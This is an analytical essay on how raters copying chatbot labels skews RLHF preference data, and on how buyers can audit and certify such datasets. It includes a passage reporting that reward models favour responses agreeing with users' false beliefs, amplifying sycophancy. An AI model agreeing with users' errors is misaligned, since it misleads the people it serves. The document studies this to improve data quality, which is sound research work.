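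This calculation treats languages as separate. In practice, a reward model shares what it learns across languages, so human labels in the other languages might bring its scores in the affected language closer to people's preferences. This effect would be weakest for questions that arise in only one language or topic.

When copying is concentrated among a few raters, its effect depends on how the project assigns work. If a tenth of the raters copy all their labels and the project assigns pairs at random, each pair still has a 10% chance of a copied label, and the average shift is the same as before. But projects often assign work by language or expertise. If ten raters handle all of the Finnish prompts and copy all their labels, α is 100% for Finnish even if it is small for the whole project.

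Raters may also copy more when a choice is difficult. Suppose raters in the third dataset consult the chatbot only on the contested fifth of pairs. An overall α of 10% is then an α of 50% on those pairs, and the labels shift from 55-to-45 in favor of A to 72.5-to-27.5 in favor of B. An auditor should therefore estimate α separately for close pairs, as well as for each language and topic, wherever there are enough labels.

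### From one pair to a whole reward model

The one-pair formula assumes that the reward model can give every pair whatever gap best fits its labels. A real model has limited capacity and usually trains on each pair once or a few times, so it has to learn what kinds of response people prefer and apply that to new responses.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons from a hidden mix of judges ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen responses and no limit on the model's capacity.

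Borda counts mix in the same way as the probabilities for a single pair, which gives a more general threshold. Let D be A's average win rate minus B's, measured with people as Dₕ and with the chatbot as Dₘ. If the two have opposite signs, the ranking reverses at

α* = Dₕ / (Dₕ − Dₘ).

Suppose short answers to a prompt win 52% of comparisons and long ones 48% when people judge, but 30% and 70% when the chatbot judges. The two preferences cancel out when the chatbot's share of the labels is α* = 4 / (4 + 40), or about 9%. If raters copied a tenth of their labels from the chatbot, the combined labels would favour long answers, even though people slightly prefer short ones.

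Actual reward models depart from the formula in ways that make weak leanings matter more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a leading one, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on MultiPref. It gave the response it scored higher an average 84% probability of being preferred on pairs where raters agreed, and 76% on pairs that most raters had called a tie. They also trained their own reward models, which favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

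Bharadwaj and colleagues found something similar with technical jargon. People chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two responses in a training pair had it. The reward models trained on this data favoured jargon much more than people did, and they contradicted the human majority on more than half of the test pairs. The slight preference for jargon in the training data may not be the only cause, since jargon often comes with other features that people like. But the result is a reason not to dismiss a shift of a few percentage points in the labels.

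Training a language model against the reward can enlarge the shift. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. At the ideal solution, a change of Δr in the score gap between two responses multiplies their relative odds by e^(Δr/λ). With λ = 0.1, the shift of 0.16 in the first example makes A about five times as likely relative to B as it would have been. With λ = 1, the shift raises A's odds relative to B by only 18%.

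Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether such score gaps predict behaviour. On prompts where the user stated or hinted at a false belief, they had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several new responses made agreement with the error more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

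The experiment suggests that the average score gap predicts which way a language model will move, but it doesn't show what made the reward models favour agreement, and the same paper's theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The gap also depends on how strong the preferences are, since Shapira and colleagues show that a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. A buyer who looks only for reversed pairs would miss copied labels that weaken people's strong preference for a correction without reversing any pair.

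## What training experiments show about the harmful level

The one-pair formula describes an ideal reward model, but researchers have also trained real ones on altered labels and measured the damage. Most flipped labels at random, so their experiments leave out the consistent bias that makes copied labels a problem. The results still show how differently the usual measures of quality respond to the same damage.

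### Accuracy under random flips

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets, starting from language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Before training, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. They conclude that performance doesn't suffer until that share reaches 30% to 40%.

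When 30% of the preference labels were flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. These percentages understate the damage, because guessing alone gets half the pairs right. If peak accuracy were 70%, a model that learned nothing would still keep 71% of it. With that peak, the worst-affected model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, would have fallen to about 55% and lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The least-affected model would have fallen to about 67% and lost a sixth.

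Alongside the swapped-choice experiment on Prolific, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Some started from DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and others from a version of Gemma with 2 billion. Wu repeated each DeBERTa run five times and each Gemma run three times, and tested the trained models on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

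DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were flipped, probably because random flips act like a loss of data. On pairs where people are almost evenly split, a dataset with a share ε of its labels flipped at random holds as much information as a clean dataset (1 − 2ε)² times its size. The table applies this formula to Wu's results.

| Labels flipped | Equivalent share of clean data | Times the data is halved | Accuracy lost, in points | Points lost per halving |
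|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 36% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 16% | 2.6 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

The last column is nearly constant, as it should be if this explanation is right, and its values are plausible. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that doubling a dataset of summaries added 1.1 points, and they measured average gains of 2.4 to 4.7 points on SafeRLHF, the dataset where more data helped most. So random flips do little harm to accuracy largely because reward models gain little from extra data.

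Accuracy can also stay stable while many individual rankings change. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Given the net loss of 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Any retraining on slightly different data changes some rankings, so the flips didn't cause all of these changes.

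In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested noise in labels that also record how strong a preference is. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 to +3, and replaced some labels with a random draw from the seven levels, which reverses the preferred response only three times in seven. The table gives the average scores on two tests of reward models, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Its second column assumes that the original labels contained no ties.

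| Labels replaced | Choices reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Afsharrad and colleagues report that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. It does on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score is 3.9 points lower. That drop could be chance. In a second test, they moved labels one level up or down, which can't reverse a choice, and RewardBench scores still varied between 80.8 and 84.6 with no clear trend.

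The damage also varied by category, which the averages don't show. With half the labels replaced, the RewardBench safety score fell by 1.9 points and the score on difficult chat questions fell by 9.2. The difficult chat score is more relevant to a buyer who cares about subtle differences between good answers.

### The reward margin

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over the test pairs, so it also reflects how far apart the two scores are. In Wu's experiment, flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the chosen response would win similarly moved towards 50%.

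The one-pair formula also predicts how much random flips shrink the score gap. The gap should halve when 25% of labels are flipped for a pair on which people are almost evenly split, 19% for a 90-to-10 pair and 8% for a 99-to-1 pair. DeBERTa's figure falls within this range and Gemma's lies above it. Wu trained each model for only one pass through the data, which was perhaps too little for Gemma's scores to reach their ideal values even with clean labels.

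A smaller margin can be harmless or even helpful. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels cut the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident. Halving every score gap leaves the rankings unchanged, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling the penalty λ, so a developer can offset it by halving λ. The margin matters more when it shrinks unevenly, because some preferences then weaken more than others.

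As the labels became less informative, the model apparently relied more on length, an easy cue. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped, although Wu chose the flips without regard to length. The effect would presumably be stronger if raters copied from a chatbot that prefers long answers.

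It is unclear how these levels carry over to the reward models that companies use, which Wu puts at 7 to 70 billion parameters or more. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, as Gemma did, but Shen and colleagues' results show no consistent trend with size. At 30% flips on HH-RLHF, their 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6% of its peak accuracy, their 1-billion-parameter model kept 90.1% and their 7-billion-parameter model kept 78.9%. A chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model kept 92.7%, but its developer had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it may have learned those preferences before the researchers flipped any.

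HH-RLHF was also already noisy. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators that 10% to 15% of the original labels were wrong. That estimate looks too low, because two judges who make independent errors would each have to be wrong about 25% of the time to agree only 63% of the time. By the one-pair formula, margins on a cleaner dataset should halve at a lower flip rate, since the margins of clear preferences shrink fastest.

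### Close pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact, while reversing those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean model after the small-margin reversals, compared with 23% after the large-margin reversals and 44% after Wu flipped half of all labels at random.

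The noise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* changed about as many labels as Wu's experiment did, also mostly on close pairs, but did far less harm. Those errors were random, while in Wu's experiment every close pair was labeled wrongly. This fits the earlier argument that a chatbot does the most harm where it consistently opposes a narrow majority.

Wu's finding that reversing close pairs does more damage than reversing clear ones is still surprising, because reversing a clear preference contradicts people more. Wu explains this by saying that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, but a reversed clear label also produces a large correction in training. The finding needs repeating on other datasets. It is also an extreme case, because a chatbot would disagree with people on only some close pairs and raters would copy only some of its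 answers.

### Effects on the language model

A reward model's effect on the language model's responses matters more than its test accuracy. To measure this effect, Wu used a small language model to write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then used each reward model to select the best of up to 64. The reward model trained on clean labels scored the selected responses. When the selecting model was also trained on clean labels, selection raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at a flip rate of 50%, selection did no better than picking at random.

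All the reward models, including the one trained on 50% flips, gave their selected responses higher scores when they had more responses to choose from. A developer who monitored only those scores would think the responses were steadily improving.

The end point of this experiment was predictable, because labels contain no information once half are flipped at random. The judge was another reward model that shared the clean labels' flaws. Wu measured how far selection moved from that model's choices, which may differ from how far it moved from people's choices.

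Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested DPO on labels flipped by a rule. The rule calculated a flip probability from features of each pair, such as its length, and flipped the label if the probability was above a cutoff, so the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of pair.

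The table shows the results for a 1-billion-parameter model on two datasets. The win rate is how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the trained model's response over one from the same model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, HH_Golden | Win rate, HH_Golden | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
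| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

Training on HH_Golden with clean labels improved the model a lot, but training with 10% of the labels flipped left it worse than before, even though it still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly. HH_Golden is unusual because its chosen and rejected responses come from visibly different sources. Accuracy with clean labels was nearly perfect, which shows how easy the sources are to tell apart, and each flipped pair trains the model to imitate the wrong one.

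The win rate on UltraFeedback fell by only seven points when 10% of the preferences were flipped. It then recovered at higher flip rates while accuracy kept falling towards chance, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, or that the judge's ratings reflected something other than the preferences in the data. Win rates also differed between models. With 20% of UltraFeedback preferences flipped and GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 62.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had one of 45.8%.

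However, HH_Golden may not be an isolated case. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a ten-point increase in flips could lower the win rate by 30%.

### Labels that models actually made

Reward models trained on a language model's labels can do well on benchmarks. Shen and colleagues compared four datasets on RewardBench. UltraFeedback, which was labelled by a language model, gave the best results in the chat category at every training size, while HH-RLHF, which was labelled by people, was best for reasoning. These datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

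Model-made labels can also look cleaner than human ones. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in several public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 6.1% of the model-labelled UltraFeedback and 39.0% of the human-labelled HH-RLHF, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, which people also labelled. A low rate shows that labels are predictable, not that they are right. If a chatbot always preferred the more formal answer, its labels would get very few flags, even where people disagreed with them. Copying a chatbot's labels could therefore make it easier for a dataset to pass this kind of check.

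Very large errors can go unnoticed. Wu reports that UltraFeedback once had a scoring bug, and that fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

Whether a good benchmark score is reassuring depends on who decided the right answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that language models favour other models trained on text they wrote. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers, and had the original three judge the students against one another.

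The bias is measured as the percentage by which a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of both judges' ratings of that student. For example, if each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias doesn't appear with every pair of judges.

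Li and colleagues then mixed the model-written answers with human-written ones. As the model-written share rose from 10% to 70%, the bias grew roughly in proportion. This is the closest experiment to a gradual contamination of human data. But the researchers varied the responses that a language model learned to imitate, and preference labels enter training differently. They also measured favouritism in the judges, so the study doesn't show how far the student models moved from what people want.

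The study does show that contamination can raise a benchmark score. One of its two benchmarks was Arena Hard, whose rankings of models correlate at 96.7% with rankings from human votes. A judge can thus rank models much as people do and still favour models related to it. If raters copied from a chatbot and the buyer tests the resulting language model with a judge related to that chatbot, the copying may raise the score. A benchmark with a fixed answer key has a similar problem if a language model helped to write the key. The advantage isn't automatic, though, since filtering by language models alone barely helped in the Skywork comparison.

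*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test that compares a model judge with human judges. GPT-4.1 judged a newly trained model against its starting point and gave it 50% wins and 22% losses. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses and recorded 51% wins and 31% losses on average. GPT-4.1 was somewhat more favourable, but one expert recorded 20% losses and the other 42%, so 50 pairs aren't enough to establish a difference between the model and human judges.

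### Training methods that tolerate errors

The harmful level also depends on how the developer trains the model. Duan and colleagues added noise to between 10% and 40% of 40,000 training pairs and compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one that represents each response by a small number of active features. At 40% noise, the second model was up to 16.7% better than the ordinary one, and about as good as the ordinary one was at 10% to 20% noise. Xu and colleagues modified DPO to estimate the chance that each pair's label was flipped. The modified version's win rate on HH_Golden was 88.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 87.7% with 30% flipped, by which point ordinary DPO had collapsed.

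These methods work if wrong labels stand out in some way. Xu and colleagues looked for errors using response length, which was also one of the features their flipping rule could use. Pan and colleagues propose excluding labels that conflict with those of similar examples.

If a chatbot consistently prefers formal answers, its labels on similar pairs will agree with one another, while human labels on those pairs will be divided. A method that removes outliers could then discard more human labels than labels copied from the chatbot. Experiments that flip labels at random or by a rule don't test for this risk.

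### Harmful levels by criterion

The table brings together the levels from these experiments. The percentages are shares of labels that the researchers changed, not values of α.

| Criterion | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs | Shen and colleagues, 350 million to 7 billion parameters | 5% to 21% of peak accuracy lost at 30% random flips |
| Accuracy on test pairs | Wu, 86 million parameters | 0.9 points lost at 10% random flips, 4.5 at 30% |
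| Benchmark score | Afsharrad and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 0 to 4 points lost when random replacement reverses 11% of choices, 3 to 9 points at 21% |
| Reward margin | Wu, 86 million and 2 billion parameters | Halved at 16.3% and 32.6% random flips |
| Close pairs | Wu, same two models | Signal nearly gone after reversing the closest 30% |
| Choosing among responses | Wu | Gain shrinks as random flips increase, none left at 50% |
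| Responses after DPO | Xu and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | At 10% rule-based flips, win rate falls from 87% to 34% on one dataset and from 67% to 60% on another |

The experiments do not establish a single harmful level. A buyer who looked only at Wu's accuracy figures might accept 10% flips, but would not after looking at HH_Golden. Most of the detail on margins, close pairs and selection comes from Wu's two small models and one noisy dataset.

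These figures look higher when expressed as the share of labels copied. At the 35% disagreement rate used earlier, raters would have to copy 29% of the labels to change 10% of them, and 47% to change the 16.3% at which DeBERTa's margin halved. But this conversion accounts only for how many labels change, not for the direction of the changes.

The conversion also reveals a gap. Copying a tenth of the labels would change 3.5% of them, and the lowest flip rate in these experiments, apart from zero, was 10%. (Deliberate poisoning is a separate case, in which an attacker picks the labels to change and much smaller shares can matter.)

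None of these experiments replaced a realistic share of human preference labels with undisclosed chatbot labels and measured how far the trained model moved from human preferences. Researchers could do this with existing techniques. They could take a dataset with several human labels per pair, replace 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with a chatbot's, and compare the resulting reward models with ones trained with the same number of labels flipped at random. The test labels would have to come from people working without access to a chatbot, and the test set would need enough close pairs to score them separately.

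## Deciding whether a dataset passes

Training experiments haven't established a single harmful level, so a buyer who wants to certify a dataset must choose how much model-written material to accept. After that, the decision can follow a fixed procedure:

1. State what the certificate will claim, and about which unit.
2. Set a tolerance, the largest α the buyer will accept, before anyone sees an estimate.
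3. Estimate α for the whole dataset, and separately by rater, vendor, batch, language and topic.
4. Add the sampling error and the systematic error to the estimate to get an upper limit.
5. Pass the dataset only if the upper limit is below the tolerance.

The buyer should set the tolerance before seeing the estimate, because a buyer who needs the data soon and has already seen an estimate of 3% can easily find reasons for a tolerance of 8%. The auditor should also choose the vocabulary and the reference corpora in advance, since either choice can change the estimate by several percentage points.

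### What the certificate claims

"Human-made" is too vague a claim to certify, and some buyers wouldn't want data limited to human work. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues compared several labelling methods against verified labels. People working without language models matched 81% of the verified labels in one group of tasks and 76% in another. A language model guided by people's corrections and by similar verified examples matched 93% and 84%. The comparison may favour the second method, because the people who verified the labels probably had access to such tools. Still, a buyer who cares most about correct answers might reasonably choose data that doesn't qualify as human-only.

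A claim can also cover only part of a record. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle private information, raters marked what each of two responses leaked or left out, chose one response and explained why. The website showed them an AI-written comparison of the two only after they had done this. A certificate for such a dataset could cover the raters' initial answers and exclude any later changes.

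For preference data, a usable claim might be "A language model wrote or substantially rewrote at most 5% of the rationales in this project." The claim is only about rationales and doesn't cover the preference labels, whose α may be very different. It covers every rationale in the project, including those the auditor didn't sample, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error.

### One audit from start to finish

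Suppose the project has several thousand raters and the buyer has set a tolerance of 5%. The auditor draws 200 raters at random, takes 100 rationales from each, and gets an estimate of 3.0% from the 20,000 rationales.

With the within-rater correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, these carry about as much information as 396 independent rationales. The sampling margin is then 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 396), or 1.7 points. For the systematic error, the auditor uses 2.4 points, the largest error in Liang and colleagues' main tests of the word-frequency method. The upper limit is

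3.0 + 1.7 + 2.4 = 7.1%.

The dataset fails, although the estimate is below the tolerance.

Adding the two errors is conservative, because the combined error would be that large only if both were near their worst in the same direction. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 2.9 points and an upper limit of 5.9%, so the dataset still fails. That formula treats the systematic error as random, but a poor model corpus produces the same error however often the auditor repeats the sampling.

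In another respect the calculation is too generous. The margin of 1.7 points leaves out the variation in raters' word habits, so the real sampling margin would be larger.

Failing the audit doesn't show that models wrote more than 5% of the rationales. Subtracting both errors from the 3.0% estimate gives a number below zero, so it's possible that no rater used a model. With this design, the dataset passes only if the estimate is below about 1.4%, and the auditor can show that models wrote more than 5% only if the estimate is above about 10.4%. An estimate between those values is inconclusive, so the contract should state who would then pay for further checks.

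A larger sample wouldn't have saved this dataset. The table shows the upper limit for three estimates, with 100 rationales from each rater.

| Estimate | 200 raters | 2,000 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 2.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 3.0% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.4% |

Adding raters reduces the sampling error but not the systematic error. Even if an unlimited sample gave an estimate of zero, the upper limit would be 2.4%, so the auditor can't certify that a dataset meets a tolerance below that.

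### How many items per rater

The sampling margin also depends on how a project divides work among its raters. The next table shows the same calculation for four public datasets, again with a correlation of 0.5 and an α of 3%. The figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from Zhang and colleagues' study of disagreement between raters.

| Dataset | Raters | Items per rater | Effective sample size | Sampling margin, in points |
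|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 | 225 | 376 | ±1.7 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 599 | 6 | 1,027 | ±1.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | 75 | 1,974 | ±0.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | about 6,400 | 19 | 12,160 | ±0.3 |

*PrivacyAlign* allowed each person to rate only six samples. Although it has less than a tenth as many items as MultiPref, it would give a more precise estimate of how common model use is among raters of that kind. However, six short explanations are too few to assess any one rater.

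Researchers already plan for clustering in other kinds of annotation. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on how people correct AI suggestions, based its sample size on an estimate that clustering would increase the variance by a factor of 1.25. In the worked audit that factor is 50.5. It isn't safe to use 1.25 for the audit, because that figure describes how people read numbers from tables, not whether they use a chatbot.

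### Groups within the total

The 3.0% in the worked audit could be an average over two vendors with very different rates. Suppose vendor A supplied 180 of the 200 raters and vendor B the other 20, and the estimates are 1% for A and 21% for B. The 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If both vendors' raters have similar backgrounds and tasks, errors in the reference corpora affect both estimates similarly and largely cancel in the comparison. An audit can therefore be better at comparing vendors than at estimating the rate for either one.

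This comparison is often difficult in real projects. In HelpSteer3, the vendor Scale AI handled the general, science and coding tasks, and Translated handled the multilingual ones. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's raters mostly called one response "better" than the other, whereas Translated's gave more hedged verdicts. They suggest that the vendors may have trained raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Ratings on the coding tasks followed the same pattern as the rest of Scale AI's work, even though the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, which is some evidence that the vendor was responsible. An auditor who found different levels of model use in these two groups would also have trouble telling whether the vendor or the tasks explained the difference. Giving both vendors a random sample of the same tasks would make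 this much easier to tell.

Requiring rationales in English can also mislead an auditor. HelpSteer3 asked for English rationales even when the task was in another language. So did Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), because its vendor needed English to check quality across regions. A rater who chooses honestly in Hindi or Portuguese may then ask a chatbot to translate the reason. The estimate for that language would be high even if people had made every choice.

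Small groups also give wide intervals. If ten raters sampled from a large pool all write without a model, the 95% upper limit on the share of the pool that uses a model is still about 26%. An auditor who tests 20 groups should expect about one to look unusual by chance. Most groups are therefore useful for deciding where to look next, and only the largest can pass or fail on their own.

Community Alignment's organisers applied a pass rule to large groups of raters, though it assessed quality rather than human origin. They divided raters into queues of 500 people from the same country and language. During a training phase, 9.4% of tasks were tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. A queue could start real work only if its raters passed at least 85% of these tests and reviewers rated at least 85% of the sampled explanations as medium or high quality. A buyer could apply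 a tolerance for α in the same way, rejecting a bad group before paying for its data.

### What a supervised sample adds

The systematic error of 2.4 points makes a low tolerance impossible. The supervised sample described earlier can reduce the part of this error that comes from old human reference text, because it provides e₀, the estimate for text that raters certainly wrote themselves.

The required size follows from how precisely the auditor needs to know e₀. Using the earlier rough figure of 1.6 points for 2,000 sentences, a margin of M points takes about

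2,000 × (1.6 / M)² sentences.

A margin of one percentage point takes about 5,100 sentences, or 3,400 rationales of one and a half sentences each. With 200 raters, that is 17 rationales per person.

If e₀ is 2.0% ± 1.0 points, the corrected estimate for the worked audit is (3.0 − 2.0) / (1 − 0.02), or about 1.0%, with a clustered sampling margin of 1.0 point. Adding both margins to the estimate gives an upper limit of 3.0%, so the dataset passes.

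This result assumes that the estimator counts all the model-written text. If it misses half because raters asked the model for a casual style, the upper limit doubles to 6.0% and the dataset fails again. The dataset passes only if the estimator catches at least 60% of the model-written text. The auditor can't check this with supervised human text, and still needs seeded mixtures that include restyled model text.

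The contract should make attendance at the sessions compulsory, since raters who can't do the work without a chatbot are the most likely to decline. The sessions also produce several thousand preference labels that people certainly made themselves, which the buyer can use in the agreement formula or keep as a clean test set for the reward model.

### The case for and against these audits

Cost is a strong argument for checking a dataset. At the prices Lambert gives, a chatbot could generate a model corpus of 20,000 rationales for less than about $200, while 20,000 human labels cost at least $20,000. Supervised sessions cost much more than the model corpus, but an auditor can run a first check without them.

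An inexpensive audit can also reveal a serious problem. If the estimate were 35%, about what Veselovsky and colleagues found for summaries on Prolific in 2023, the lower limit in the worked design would be about 28%, and no plausible error in the references would bring that below 5%. Repeating the audit on each batch would show whether model use is rising, and would not require accusing any individual rater.

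A failed audit doesn't show the buyer which texts to delete, so some researchers screen texts individually. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) ran the Pangram detector on every rationale and excluded participants who had used a model to write theirs, because such rationales would undermine the validity of the preference judgments. This precaution is reasonable when a study can replace participants, but it doesn't catch someone who copies a chatbot's choice and writes the reason themselves.

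A text audit can't detect this either. For the choices themselves, Zhang and colleagues suggest judging the quality of a whole dataset by the distribution of their peer-prediction scores across raters. But a buyer can't compare that distribution with a tolerance for α, which is a fraction.

Restyling is the hardest problem to solve. A vendor whose payment depends on the result could run the same estimator, find the words that raise the score and ask a chatbot to avoid them. The auditor can make this harder by keeping part of the vocabulary secret and changing it between audits. But the estimators may still fail when vendors try to beat them, and nobody appears to have tested this.

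### After a failure

If model use is concentrated in one group, the buyer can discard that group's work and collect it again. In the two-vendor example, dropping vendor B removes a tenth of the data and lowers the estimate to 1.0%. With the remaining 180 raters, the upper limit is 1.0 + 1.0 + 2.4 = 4.4%, which passes. The auditor should confirm the lower estimate on a fresh sample, because dropping whichever group scored highest lowers the estimate even if the groups differ only by chance. The new work also needs to be collected under different conditions, or raters will have the same reasons to use a chatbot.

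A buyer who can't afford new data could give less weight in training to raters suspected of using a model. If the auditor estimates that a model wrote 40% of one person's rationales, that person's labels might each get a weight of 0.6. This helps if a few raters account for most of the model use. If everyone uses a model for a tenth of their work, all the weights are equal and the weighting has no effect. This method also assumes that the share of a rater's rationales written by a model is close to the share of their labels chosen by one.

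*RE-PO* (2025) describes how to learn such weights from the choices alone. The method estimates each rater's reliability while training the language model, which is possible on MultiPref because the dataset identifies its raters by number. There it found a reliable majority and a substantial group of raters who deserved less weight. (*RE-PO* counts 227 raters in the training data, more than the 189 in the table above.) The resulting models did better than ones trained with ordinary DPO, according to language-model judges. But a rater who copies a strong chatbot may look very reliable, so the method could give that person more weight.

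Automatic cleaning raises the same difficulty. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for removing or correcting doubtful preference data. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The most consistent method used six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them scored the rejected response above the chosen one. The table gives the average scores.

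| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee, pair removed | Committee, label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs worked better than flipping their labels. Yeh and Li read a sample of the pairs the committee had rejected from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, which changing the label cannot fix.

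On HelpSteer2, which people had labelled with more quality control than HH-RLHF, five of the 13 cleaning methods raised the score and eight lowered it. Committee removal also lowered the score on HelpSteer2 for three of the four other language models that Yeh and Li trained. A buyer therefore can't assume that cleaning a carefully made dataset will improve it.

Using the committee to clean a dataset that has failed an audit for model use could make the problem worse. Suppose raters copied 10% of the labels, and the committee agrees with 85% of the copied labels but only 65% of the human ones. Removing every label the committee disagrees with discards 35% of the human labels and 15% of the copied ones, so α rises from 10% to 12.7%. Flipping those labels instead would replace human choices with the committee's, which the buyer wanted to avoid. The benchmark can't reveal this, because models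 also judged the results. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels they couldn't measure how many bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it removed.

Noise-robust training keeps all the data but limits the influence of labels that look wrong. In the version proposed by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, each pair gets its own correction, δ:

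P(chosen response wins) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ).

With a positive correction δ, training can treat a surprising label as an error instead of changing the reward model's scores to fit it. Training adds a penalty of λδ, so most corrections stay at zero. In ordinary training, a pair pushes its two scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which approaches 1 when the rejected response scores far above the chosen one. With the correction, this force can't exceed λ. If λ is 0.8, the limit applies when the rejected response scores more than 1.39 points above the chosen one.

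Bukharin and colleagues prove that this can recover the true rewards about as accurately as clean data would, as long as the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Copied labels are unlikely to meet that condition. If raters copy 5% of their labels, they copy 500 out of 10,000 and 50,000 out of a million.

The experiments are more encouraging. In one test, simulated raters consistently judged a robot's movements mainly by the last few moments. When this bias was strongest, the method raised one robot's performance from 69% to 79% of what training on the true reward achieved. On human preference data, the method applied corrections to 1.2% of dialogue labels and 10.8% of summary labels, and Claude 3 disagreed with the labels it chose to correct more often than with the rest. This suggests the method would not correct most labels copied from a chatbot.

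The buyer's remaining option is to keep the data and change its description to something accurate, such as "up to 7% of rationales may be model-written." Some buyers will accept such data at a lower price.

### What public datasets document

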